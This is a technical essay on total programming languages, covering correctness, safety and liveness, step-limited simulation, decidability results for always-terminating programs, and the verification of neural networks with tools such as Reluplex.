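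A total language would reject the division loop as it stands, because no termination measure works when y is 0. If the programmer uses Lean's default results for that case, q = 0 and r = x, the program always stops, but its result for y = 0 breaks the condition r < y, which no natural number r can meet when y is 0.

Apart from proving that a program has no infinite loops, Hoare thought it was probably better to prove only partial correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning when it abandons a run. A proof that the program always finishes would also have to rule out a number growing too large, the memory filling up and the operating system cutting the program off, all of which depend on the particular machine.

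Termination is the special case of total correctness in which the final condition is always true. A compiler that guarantees termination therefore guarantees total correctness for a specification that accepts every result.

### Three sorting functions

The following functions each take a list of numbers and return a list of numbers. The first uses a helper, `insert`, which puts a number into its proper place in a sorted list.

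```
insert x []          = [x]
insert x (y :: rest) = if x <= y then x :: y :: rest
                       else y :: insert x rest

insertionSort []          = []
insertionSort (x :: rest) = insert x (insertionSort rest)

emptySort xs = []

sameSort xs = xs
```

A total language accepts all three. Both recursive functions call themselves only on `rest`, a smaller part of their input, and the other two functions do not call themselves. The compiler also checks that each function returns a list of numbers, but it accepts any such list. Turner describes the general guarantee in the same way, since an expression of integer type in a total language always evaluates successfully to an integer, but it can be any integer.

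A specification of sorting must require the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

| Function | Output for [3, 1, 2] | Output in ascending order? | Same elements as the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `insertionSort` | [1, 2, 3] | always | always |
| `emptySort` | [] | always | only if the input is empty |
| `sameSort` | [3, 1, 2] | only if the input is already in order | always |

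`emptySort` is totally correct if the programmer mistakenly requires only that the output be in ascending order, and `sameSort` is totally correct if the programmer mistakenly requires only that it have the same elements as the input. Requiring both conditions excludes these two functions, and a programmer can prove in the language itself that `insertionSort` meets them. All three functions pass the termination check, which does not supply that proof.

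The usual proof of Rice's theorem fails when every program stops, so whether an algorithm could detect wrong results in a total language requires a separate argument. user1138 argues that the theorem makes such detection impossible even in a total language, but that does not follow.

Whether a wrong result does harm depends on how it is used. Suppose a fire service uses one of these functions to sort emergency calls by urgency. With `emptySort`, the list of calls is always empty, so no crew responds. With `sameSort`, crews answer calls in the order they arrive, which is harmless on a quiet night but bad on a busy one.

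A correct function can also do harm. If the service gives its least urgent calls the number 1, ascending order puts calls about burning buildings last. `insertionSort` is still totally correct, but its specification is wrong. Hoare thought the most important thing about a program is that it does what its user wants, and he offered his method for cases where those intentions can be described rigorously. A proof of correctness covers only the intentions included in the description.

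### Safety and liveness

Partial and total correctness suit programs that take an input, compute and stop, but many programs work differently. In the 1970s, Leslie Lamport was writing algorithms for processes that run at the same time and interact. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few of these algorithms were supposed to terminate, so he had to generalise the two notions.

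Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for a fixed number of them, and a consumer takes them out. Lamport proved the safety property that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. A liveness property for the same system would be that every message eventually leaves the buffer. If the producer never sends anything, the system satisfies the safety property but is useless.

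Alpern and Schneider (1985) give the exact definitions in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is a set of executions.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P.

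A "continuation" here is any sequence of states, including ones the program could never produce. "Never prints the password" is a safety property because nothing that happens after the password is printed can undo the violation. Partial correctness is also a safety property, and its bad event is stopping with a wrong result. Termination is a liveness property because however long a run has lasted, it could still stop later.

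With these definitions, we can prove that termination alone implies no safety property except the trivial one that every execution satisfies. Let S be a safety property that some execution violates. That execution has a finite beginning such that every execution starting with it violates S. The beginning can still be continued until the program stops. The resulting execution terminates and violates S, so termination does not imply S. The argument relies only on termination being a liveness property, so it works for every other liveness property as well.

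In the other direction, a program that never prints the password may still run forever. Here is one program for each combination:

| | Never prints the password | Prints the password |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | `print("hello")` | `print(password)` |
| Runs forever | `while True: print("hello")` | `while True: print(password)` |

A total language with a print command would accept both programs in the top row and reject both in the bottom row. One accepted program prints the password, and one rejected program only prints a greeting.

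Some safety properties imply termination. "Stops within 1,000 steps" is a safety property because a violation is evident once the program takes step 1,001, and any program with this property terminates. A deadline is therefore a stronger requirement than termination, which is a liveness property rather than a safety property.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C contain every execution whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. C is a safety property, because any execution outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. Let L contain everything in P and everything outside C. L is a liveness property, because every finite beginning either has a continuation in P or has only continuations outside C, and L contains all of these continuations. An execution is in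 both C and L exactly when it is in P. For an input that has a right answer, if P is total correctness, then C is partial correctness and L is termination.

A proof of a safety property relies on an invariant, as in Hoare's proof of the division program, while a proof of a liveness property relies on something that cannot decrease forever. The termination check in a total language automates the second method, so it does not prove properties that need an invariant.

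"Safety" and "liveness" have narrower meanings here than in everyday use. "Eventually deletes every file" is a liveness property, and "never sounds the fire alarm" is a safety property. A proof of a safety property is reassuring only if people have reason to fear the event it rules out.

Total languages often guarantee some useful safety properties, but these come from features other than guaranteed termination. Haskell for All's *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020) argues that the absence of Turing-completeness does not by itself give many safety guarantees, but that designers who want a total language have to get several other things right, such as forbidding arbitrary side effects, which are anything a program does besides returning a result. Dhall's ban on them limits what a configuration file can do to the computer that reads it. The same ban would protect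 the computer just as well in a language that allows endless loops.

### Any program, with a step limit

The proof above shows that termination does not imply safety in general. More concretely, a simple construction shows that a total language can reproduce nearly anything an ordinary program does.

Take any program p in any programming language. Let t be a computable function that gives a whole number for every input, and let d be a default value. Define a new function:

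- If p stops on input x within t(x) steps, limited(x) is p's output on x.
- Otherwise, limited(x) is d.

This function is total even if p is not. To write it in a total language, we need a function `step` that carries out one instruction of p and changes nothing if p has already finished:

```
run 0       s = s
run (n + 1) s = run n (step s)

limited x = result (run (t x) (start x))
```

Here, s records all of p's memory and p's current position in the code. `start x` is the record at the beginning of a run on x, and `result` returns p's output if p has finished and d if it has not. The only recursion is in `run`, which counts down from t(x) to 0, so the compiler accepts it whatever p does.

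Programmers call the counter fuel. matklad shows that counted loops and basic arithmetic are enough to simulate a Turing machine this way. The machine's memory is a tape of zeros and ones, and three numbers record its internal state, the tape to the left of its reading position and the tape to the right. Reading a symbol means taking a remainder on division by 2, and moving along the tape means halving one tape number and doubling the other.

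The total language has to be able to express the step limit t. Every total language lacks some computable functions, so it cannot express every limit, but it can express practical ones. A limit of 2^(2^n) steps for an input of size n is easy to express, and matklad notes that it is plenty for normal algorithms.

If p returns a harmful output within t(x) steps, under any definition of harm, then limited returns the same output. Rewriting p this way therefore removes only the harmful outputs that take longer than the limit. Suppose that the limit is 10^36 steps for every input. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would not have reached it yet, so limited can still deliver every harmful output that p could deliver in practice.

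A tight limit, however, can prevent harm. If `p` needs an hour to find a harmful output and the limit allows a second, `limited` will not find it. But this protection comes from the size of the limit, which a programmer can impose in any language. matklad notes that implementers of existing languages can count steps and make a program stop with an error after a billion.

The construction is standard practice among users of total languages. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, describes fuel as a common technique and cites its use in a verified parser, a program that analyses the structure of text, which reads from a stream that might never end. Turner called a version of the construction an inelegant "sledge-hammer". His version requires a known upper limit on the original algorithm's running time, so the program never returns the default value.

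McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* gives a "petrol-driven" way to run recursive functions in Agda, which uses one unit of fuel for each recursive call and returns `no` if the fuel runs out. More fuel can turn a `no` into an answer but can never change an answer already given. An Agda user can leave the amount of fuel open and add to it for as long as they are willing to wait. McBride concludes that advocates of total programming, himself included, are prone to a "false confession" when they say that it gives up Turing-completeness. A total language therefore need not stop programmers from writing what they need, but for the same reason it cannot be relied on to stop a program from doing harm.

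### Hanging and deadlines

A total language excludes one kind of failure, a computation that never finishes. This matters for safety when the lack of an answer is itself dangerous. For example, a controller might read track sensors and set a railway signal. If its calculation hangs while the signal is green, the signal stays green when the next train comes. A total function always finishes, so the controller can then set the signal again.

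Alpern and Schneider call the corresponding property guaranteed service, meaning that every request eventually receives a response. This is too weak for a railway, which needs responses by a deadline because one that arrives an hour late is as bad as none. As matklad points out, a program that never terminates is no different in practice from one that terminates after a billion years, and anyone who has to prevent the first also has to prevent the second.

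The step limit can provide a deadline if t is small and each step takes a known time. It also requires the engineer to choose a default value. For the railway signal, the obvious choice is red. A default of "leave the signal as it is" would also make the function total, but it would keep the danger the engineer wanted to remove.

The guarantee also applies only once a function has its input. If the controller waits for a reading from a broken sensor, the calculation never begins, so the guarantee does not help.

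An attacker can also exploit hanging by sending a server a file that takes so long to process that the server can do nothing else. Totality does not prevent this attack, because total programs can also run practically forever. According to matklad, effective defences are a step limit or processing time that is obviously proportional to the size of the input. Totality may still reduce accidents. Increment's *It doesn’t have to be Turing complete to be useful* argues that a language without unbounded loops tends to make it harder to write programs that use deceptively large amounts of time or memory, even where it cannot guarantee a limit.

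### Programs that never answer

A program that never stops never delivers a harmful answer, so one could object that a total language makes some programs more dangerous. Suppose a bank's program searches for evidence that a payment is legitimate and approves the payment when it finds some. If there is no such evidence, the search runs forever and the payment is never made. A total version with a step limit has to return something when it reaches the limit, and if a careless programmer has made "approve" the default, it will make payments that the original never would.

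The objection holds for systems that affect the world only through their final answer, provided that nobody is harmed by waiting for it. The bank's program roughly fits, but a customer could be harmed if a payment never arrives. A program that looks for new chess openings overnight is a better example.

The objection fails for a smoke detector. If its program hangs, it never gives a false alarm, but it also gives no alarm during a fire. The objection also fails for systems that act while they run, such as web servers, operating systems and the communicating processes that Lamport studied. These normally run without end, and they can still do harm along the way.

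Even where the objection holds, it applies to bad default values rather than to total languages. The bank's programmer can make the default "no decision", which approves nothing. If the original program is partially correct, meaning that every payment it approves is legitimate, then the limited version is too, because it approves only payments that the original would have approved. The customer also learns that the search has ended without a decision, which the original program could never report.

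## What can be decided about programs that always stop

Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program in a general-purpose language. In a total language, some of these properties become decidable. For example, "returns 0 on input 0" is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, and a computer can check it by running the program on 0. This method always gives an answer in a total language because every run ends, though it may take impractically long, whereas a Python program may run forever.

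The usual proof of the theorem, such as the one in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), does not apply here because it starts from a program that loops on every input.

Rice's theorem does not extend to any total language that can express two different functions. The two functions differ on some input x. If one of them returns y on x, then "returns y on input x" is a non-trivial semantic property, and it can be decided by running the program on x.

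The number of runs can depend on the program. Matos (2015), in *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primite recursive functions*, gives the example of deciding whether a program's outputs on 1, 2, ..., n are all prime, where n is its output on 0. For a program that returns 2x + 3, n is 3 and the outputs are 5, 7 and 9, so the answer is no.

However, the algorithm that decides "returns 0 on input 0" cannot be a program in the same total language, if that language can do simple operations on text. Suppose it were such a program, Z, which returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then we could write a program E that takes a program text p, builds the text of a new program that ignores its input and runs p on p's own text, and returns Z's answer about the new program. If we run E on its own text, the new program returns the same result as E. If that result is 0, Z answers 1, so E returns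 1. If it is not 0, Z answers 0, so E returns 0. Both cases are contradictions, so Z has to be written in a more powerful language.

### A forbidden output

Let M be any program together with a fixed input, and define

- f(n) = 1 if M has halted within n steps,
- f(n) = 0 otherwise.

The function `run` from the step-limit construction makes f easy to write in a total language:

```
f n = if halted (run n start) then 1 else 0
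```

Here `halted` checks whether M has finished, and `start` takes no input because M already has its own. Like `limited`, f always stops, whatever M does. It is also primitive recursive, so a program with only counted loops can compute it.

For a program M, let f(n) be 1 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. If M halts at step 4, the outputs of f, starting from f(0), are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. If M never halts, every output is 0. So f returns 1 for some input if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could decide, for every total program, whether it ever returns 1 would therefore solve the halting problem. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) uses this reduction to show that the question is undecidable even for primitive recursive functions.

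Suppose n is the number of messages a system has received, and f(n) is 0 for "do nothing" or 1 for "delete the user's files". Each version of f responds to every message in finite time, but no algorithm can determine for every version whether it will ever delete the files.

The same method works for correctness. Here is a function that sorts a list, unless M has halted within as many steps as the list has elements:

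```
h xs = if halted (run (length xs) start) then []
       else insertionSort xs
```

Given a Turing machine M, let h be the program that runs M for as many steps as its input list has elements, then returns the sorted list if M is still running and the empty list if M has halted. If M never halts, h sorts every list correctly. If M halts at step k, h returns the empty list for every list of k or more elements. An algorithm that accepted exactly the correct sorting programs in a total language would therefore decide whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every M. The lecture notes introduce Rice's theorem with the question of whether a program returns n + 1 for every n. This is also undecidable in a total language, because a program can return n + 1 if M is still running after n steps and 0 once M has halted.

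This works for almost any judge function. Suppose the language has a program G whose outputs always pass the judge, and a program B whose outputs fail on infinitely many inputs. We can write a program that, on an input of size n, returns G's output if M is still running after n steps and B's output otherwise. Its outputs always pass exactly when M never halts. Melo and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs always pass, and this construction shows that the question remains undecidable even if we consider only models that halt.

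The exceptions include judges that can reject outputs on only a few known inputs, because a computer can run the program on those inputs. If the judge's verdict depends only on the output, not the input, the question is decidable only if the judge accepts every output or rejects every output. Matos also considers restrictions on the inputs. If only finitely many inputs can reach the program, a computer can in principle try them all.

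### Searching for a violation

As with programs in general, a search can find a violation but cannot confirm that there is none. If M halts at step k, evaluating f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on reveals this at f(k). But if the first million values are all 0, we know only that M runs for at least a million steps.

This problem also affects programs that have nothing to do with simulated machines. For example, a program could take a number n and return 1 if more of the numbers from 1 to n have an even number of prime factors than an odd number, and 0 otherwise. Prime factors are counted with repetition, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that the numbers with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count from n = 2 onwards, which would mean the program always returns 0 for those inputs. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this is false. The first failure is at 906,150,257,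 so testing every input from 2 to 900 million would have found nothing wrong.

In other cases nobody knows the answer. A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its smaller divisors. A few lines of code are enough for a program that returns 1 if n is odd and perfect, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians have proved that this program returns 0 for every n below 10^1500, but they don't know whether it ever returns 1.

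Gödel's theorem limits proofs about the outputs of total programs as well as proofs that programs stop. For example, a total program can take a number n and return 1 if the nth proof in a consistent axiom system ends in a contradiction, and 0 otherwise. The system can prove by calculation that the output is 0 for any particular n, but it cannot prove that the output is 0 for every n.

The function f also shows that a verification method can't judge programs only by the function they compute. Suppose a method never approves a program that returns 1 on some input, but does approve the one-line program that always returns 0. If it approved every program that computes the same function as the one-line program, it would approve f exactly when M runs forever. It would then confirm every case of a program running forever, which no algorithm can do. So every reliable method fails to approve some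 programs that always return 0, and the way a programmer writes a function can determine whether anyone is able to verify it.

### Hoyrup's theorem

Running a program on finitely many inputs can decide some of its semantic properties. For primitive recursive functions, an algorithm that receives the function's text can decide more properties than one that can only ask for its values. Matos had conjectured the opposite on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and the logician Joel David Hamkins called the question very subtle. Mathieu Hoyrup disproved the conjecture with a simple counterexample.

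His idea is to measure how complicated the beginning of a function is. He numbers the programs of a total language 0, 1, 2 and so on, and defines the complexity of a finite list of values as the number of the first program whose outputs begin with those values. A computer can find this number by running program 0, then program 1, and so on until one matches, because every program stops. In a general-purpose language, the search could get stuck on a program that runs forever. The similar measure for such languages is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text, and it is not computable.

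Hoyrup's property depends on a limit h, which can be any computable function that never decreases and is unbounded. A function has the property if, for every n, the complexity of its first n outputs is at most h(n).

For example, let h(n) = n, and let the list of programs begin as follows: program 0 returns 0, program 1 returns x, program 2 returns x² and program 3 returns 2x + 1.

| n (also the limit) | First n outputs of x² | Complexity | First n outputs of 2x + 1 | Complexity |
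|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4 | 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3 |

The function x² has the property, and 2x + 1 lacks it because a complexity of 3 exceeds the limit at n = 1. The table stops at 4, but the answer for x² covers every n. Program 2 produces all the outputs of x², so the complexity of any beginning is at most 2. The limit is at least 2 from n = 2 onwards, so we need to check only n = 0 and n = 1. In general, for program i, we need to check only the finitely many values of n for which h(n) is less than i.

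The property is semantic because it depends only on a program's outputs. If program 500 also squares its input, deciding the question from program 500 takes more checks but gives the same answer.

Someone who can only ask for a program's outputs cannot decide whether it has this property. After seeing 0, 1, 4 and 9, they know that the limit for the first five outputs is 5. Only programs 0 to 5 could keep the complexity of those outputs within the limit, so at most six values for the fifth output would respect it, and any other would break it. However many outputs they have seen, a later one could still break its limit. Someone who has the program's text knows its number, which puts a ceiling on the complexity of all its outputs.

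Hoyrup (2018), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, a note he first posted in 2015, proved that nothing else is needed. A semantic property is semi-decidable exactly when some algorithm can list pairs of a finite sequence v and a limit h, possibly infinitely many, such that a function has the property if and only if at least one pair meets both of these conditions:

- The function's first outputs are v.
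- For every n, the complexity of its first n outputs is at most h(n).

A property is decidable exactly when both it and its negation have this form. The theorem covers any class of total functions whose programs a computer can list and run, such as the primitive recursive functions, the functions computable in polynomial time, and the functions that a fixed axiom system can prove total. Hoyrup also presented the result in a 2016 conference paper, *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions*, whose abstract describes the second condition as requiring that every finite part of the function can be compressed to some extent.

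The proof also shows that, for a semantic question about all programs in a total language, the text adds nothing to the ability to run the program except a bound on its complexity. Suppose a property is semi-decidable from the text. Hoyrup shows that someone without the text can also confirm it if they can run the program and know such a bound, a number k that is at least as large as the number of a program for the same function. They list programs 0 to k, cross out each one whose outputs turn out to differ from the function's, and mark each one that the original algorithm confirms. If the function has the property, every program on the list is eventually crossed out or marked, and they can then answer "yes".

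A program's text helps even less if the program always stops but is written in a general-purpose language. A theorem that Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield published in 1957 implies that the text then makes no additional property decidable.

The new decidable properties are of little help in judging whether a program is harmful. Low complexity does not mean that a program is safe. A program that returns 1 when n = 2^1000 and 0 otherwise is very short, and its first 2^1000 outputs are the same as those of the program that always returns 0. A complex program is not necessarily dangerous either, since a long table of correct answers is also complex.

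### Degrees of undecidability

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. Logicians sort them by the form of the statement in question, in a classification called the arithmetic hierarchy. These are its lowest levels:

| Level | Form of the statement | What a search can confirm | Example of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidable | A finite calculation settles it | Truth and falsity | This total program returns 0 on input 0 |
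| Σ₁ | Some n passes a decidable test | Truth | This program stops on input 0 |
| Π₁ | Every n passes a decidable test | Falsity | No odd number is perfect |
| Π₂ | For every m, some n passes a decidable test on m and n | In general, neither | There are infinitely many twin primes |

Shen (2019), in *Universal statements and Kolmogorov complexity*, gives the nonexistence of odd perfect numbers, Fermat's last theorem and the claim that a program runs forever as examples of Π₁ statements. He classes the twin prime and Collatz conjectures as Π₂. The twin prime conjecture says there are infinitely many pairs of primes such as 11 and 13, meaning that for every m there is a larger prime n for which n + 2 is also prime. Neither finding one such pair nor failing to find one after a long search settles the conjecture.

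Matos compares the levels of several questions for primitive recursive functions and for partial functions. In the table below, the questions about general-purpose programs concern only the inputs on which the program stops.

| Question about a program | Primitive recursive | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Does it return 0 on input 0? | decidable | Σ₁ |
| Is it injective, meaning that different inputs never give the same output? | Π₁ | Π₁ |
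| Does its range have exactly one element, meaning that it returns the same single value every time? | Π₁ | harder than Σ₁ and Π₁, easier than Π₂ |
| Is it surjective, meaning that every natural number is an output? | Π₂ | Π₂ |

Guaranteed termination makes the first and third questions easier. For a general-purpose program, a computer can begin by answering "no" to the question about one value, change to "yes" when the program first returns something, and change back to "no" if a different value appears. The final answer is right, but an observer may never know that it is final. A total program always returns a first value, so the computer can begin with "yes" and change to "no" only if a different value appears.

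The other two questions are as hard as before. For injectivity, take the function that returns n while M is still running after n steps and 0 afterwards. If M never halts, the function returns n for every n, so it is injective. If M halts at step k, the function returns 0 on both 0 and k, so it is not injective.

Surjectivity is harder still. Take any general-purpose program p, list all pairs of natural numbers, and let each number n stand for the nth pair (x, s). Write a program that returns x + 1 if p stops on x within s steps, and 0 otherwise. This program is primitive recursive. Its outputs include x + 1 exactly when p stops on x, so it is surjective exactly when p stops on every input. Deciding whether a program that always stops is surjective is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a general-purpose program stops on every input. This is the harder form of the halting problem,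 in which neither the "yes" answers nor the "no" answers can all be confirmed by search.

Suppose a clinic's scheduling program takes the number of an appointment slot and returns the number of the patient who gets it. If the program is written in a total language, it always assigns a patient to the slot. Every patient eventually gets an appointment exactly when the function the program computes is surjective. No algorithm can decide this for every such program, or even confirm it in every case where it is true.

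Whether a program ever returns a forbidden output also stays at the same level, since "never returns 1" is Π₁ for both general-purpose and primitive recursive programs.

### The dispute over early termination

In February 2026, user1138 argued that "early termination", defined as "halting at an unintended point with incorrect output", is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable even in a total language. WCSTombs, a reader, replied that the theorem concerns the full set of partial computable functions and that it's easy to construct total languages with decidable properties, but thought a similar theorem might still hold for some interesting total languages.

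The reply is right about Rice's theorem but concedes too much. The exact analogue of the theorem fails in every total language that can express more than one function, as the example of two functions that differ on some input showed. A property can therefore be semantic and non-trivial and still be decidable in a total language, so user1138's argument does not work.

However, the conclusion is correct for most practical total languages. The function h above sorts correctly exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide correctness for all programs in a language that can express h. Any language with counted loops and basic arithmetic can express h.

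The phrase "unintended point" could also refer to a place in the code. In that sense the property is not semantic, since two programs can return the same outputs from different lines, and Rice's theorem wouldn't apply even to a general-purpose language. But the question is still undecidable. Consider this program:

```
g n = if halted (run n start) then 0   -- exit A
      else 0                           -- exit B
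```

It returns 0 on every input, but it leaves through exit A on some input exactly when M halts.

Some total languages avoid this difficulty, as the reply suggests, because they are too weak to simulate M. If every program has the form ax + b, with fixed natural numbers a and b and input x, a little algebra shows whether the output is ever 1. But the difficulty returns in languages that are not much stronger. Suppose that programs have no loops, recursion or if-statements, and can only add, subtract and multiply whole numbers, some of which are inputs. One such program computes x² − 2y² − 1, which is 0 when x = 3 and y = 2. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, based on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can decide for every such program whether any input makes it return 0.

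user1138 also claims that proving a correct exit requires step-by-step verification, which "is itself the halting problem". For a single input, this is false in a total language. A computer can run the program to its end and compare the output with the specification, provided that the specification is decidable. The undecidable question concerns all inputs of all programs. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes about Rice's theorem, such a result does not prevent a machine from giving the right answer about a particular function. A proof that `insertionSort` is correct, for instance, can reason about its two equations without following the steps of any run.

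## Finite inputs and the cost of checking them all

The undecidable questions about total programs concern infinitely many inputs. If a program always stops and its inputs have a fixed maximum length, there are only finitely many inputs, and a computer can try them all:

```
def passes(program, inputs, acceptable):
    for x in inputs:
        if not acceptable(x, program(x)):
            return False
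    return True
```

`acceptable` is a judge function that always finishes. The loop ends because the list of inputs is finite and every run of the program ends, and the answer is right because the loop checks every input. The same algorithm answers the question for every such program, so the question is decidable. This includes programs that draw random numbers, if we count those numbers as part of the input.

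The earlier proof of undecidability used a function f that returns 1 on input n if a machine M has halted within n steps. If n can be at most 1,000, then f returns 1 on some input exactly when M halts within 1,000 steps, which a computer can check by running M for 1,000 steps.

A real computer has finite memory, so it can hold only finitely many different inputs, and in principle all of them could be checked. Some arguments about AI rely on this finiteness. Critics respond with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which concerns all finite structures, with no limit on their size.

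### The cost in numbers

The table below assumes a computer that runs the program a billion times per second.

| Input | Number of possible inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 2^32, about 4 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2^64, about 2 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| Five 32-bit numbers | 2^160, about 10^48 | 5 × 10^31 years |
| A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, 8 bits a pixel | 2^6,272, about 10^1,888 | 4 × 10^1,871 years |
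| A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000^1,000, about 10^4,699 | 3 × 10^4,682 years |

The image is the size of those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write. Including all texts shorter than 1,000 tokens would raise the last total by about 0.002%, because nearly all possible texts of up to 1,000 tokens are exactly 1,000 tokens long.

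Faster hardware hardly helps, because doubling a computer's speed lets it handle only one more bit of input in the same time. A computer a trillion times faster gains about 40 bits, or five pixels. If every atom in the observable universe had tried 10^18 images per second since the Big Bang, they would have tried fewer than 10^116 of the 10^1,888 possible images.

Exhaustive checking is therefore practical for a function of one 32-bit number but infeasible for a classifier of tiny greyscale images. Proving something about the classifier requires a method that covers many inputs at a time.

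### Neural networks as programs that always stop

A neural network consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. In a simple network, each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a further function, commonly ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. One pass through the network takes a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so it stops whatever the weights are. A language model writes text by repeating such passes, one for each token, and a limit on the length of the text makes the whole run stop.

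A programmer could write all this in a total language with counted loops. But guaranteed termination would add nothing for networks of this kind, and the hard questions would still be about their outputs.

These questions are hard even for simple networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution. Here the solution is an input that violates the property, and running the network once on that input confirms it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody knows a method for solving them that avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

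A set of test networks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, helps to explain the difficulty. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Edoardo Manino built these networks from logical formulas. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", in which each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). This clause fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The node ReLU(c − a − b) returns 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network can therefore compute two outputs:

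- The first is 1 minus the sum of the clause nodes, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The second adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable x. This is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive if x lies in between, so it detects inputs that are not truth values.

The formula can be true exactly when some input between 0 and 1 makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Deciding whether a formula can be true is the classic NP-complete problem, so a method that quickly verified every ReLU network would also solve that problem quickly.

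NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Manino's formulas have up to 100 variables and therefore up to about 10^30 combinations of truth values, yet four programs in the 2026 competition solved all 100 test cases.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

Each ReLU node is either active, passing its value on, or inactive, returning 0. If we fix which nodes are active, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. Linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then determine whether any input consistent with this choice violates the property.

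A network with n nodes has at most 2^n such cases. This makes the question decidable even if the inputs are real numbers, although every interval contains infinitely many of them. But a network with 300 nodes can have up to about 2 × 10^90 cases.

Katz and colleagues reduced the number of cases with Reluplex, a program that searches for a violating input while letting some nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs these nodes one by one and splits a node into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. Many nodes turn out not to matter during the search.

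Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, receives data about the aircraft and an intruder, and recommends either a turn or no action. Reluplex proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

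### Checking a whole region at once

Most verifiers today compute bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task as showing that no input in a given region produces an output in a given unsafe set. For example, the region might contain every image that differs only slightly from a particular photograph of a cat, and the unsafe set every output that ranks another label above "cat".

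Here is a small network with two nodes:

```
output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)
```

The output is always the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. This is true because the output never exceeds 1.

1. The simplest method tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each node. Both nodes lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because the method overlooks that the two nodes can't both be large.
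2. Splitting the region repairs this. If x is between −1 and 0, the first node is 0, so the sum is at most 1. The same limit holds between 0 and 1, where the second node is 0. Two calculations now cover every x.
3. A better method tracks straight lines instead of single numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to exactly 1, so the proof needs no splitting.

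Each method covers infinitely many inputs in a few steps, but the first is too imprecise to give a useful answer here. In a deep network, imprecision in one layer carries into the next, and the final limits may be too loose to prove anything. Splitting restores precision, but the number of pieces can double with each split, so the check can again take exponential time.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it eventually proves or disproves every property it is given. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that leading verifiers are usually sound but incomplete, so that they can handle large networks. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a true property, as may a complete verifier that reaches its time limit.

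A verifier can cover far more inputs than enumeration could. One set of tests in the 2026 competition uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 colour values, and allows each value to change by up to one step out of 255. Such a region contains up to 3^3,072, or about 10^1,466, digital images, and a verifier can cover them all in under 100 seconds. But there are about 10^7,398 images of this size, so each proof leaves almost all of them unexamined. Each proof also shows only that the network's label stays the same within the region, so a person still has to judge whether that label is right.

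### What verifiers manage now

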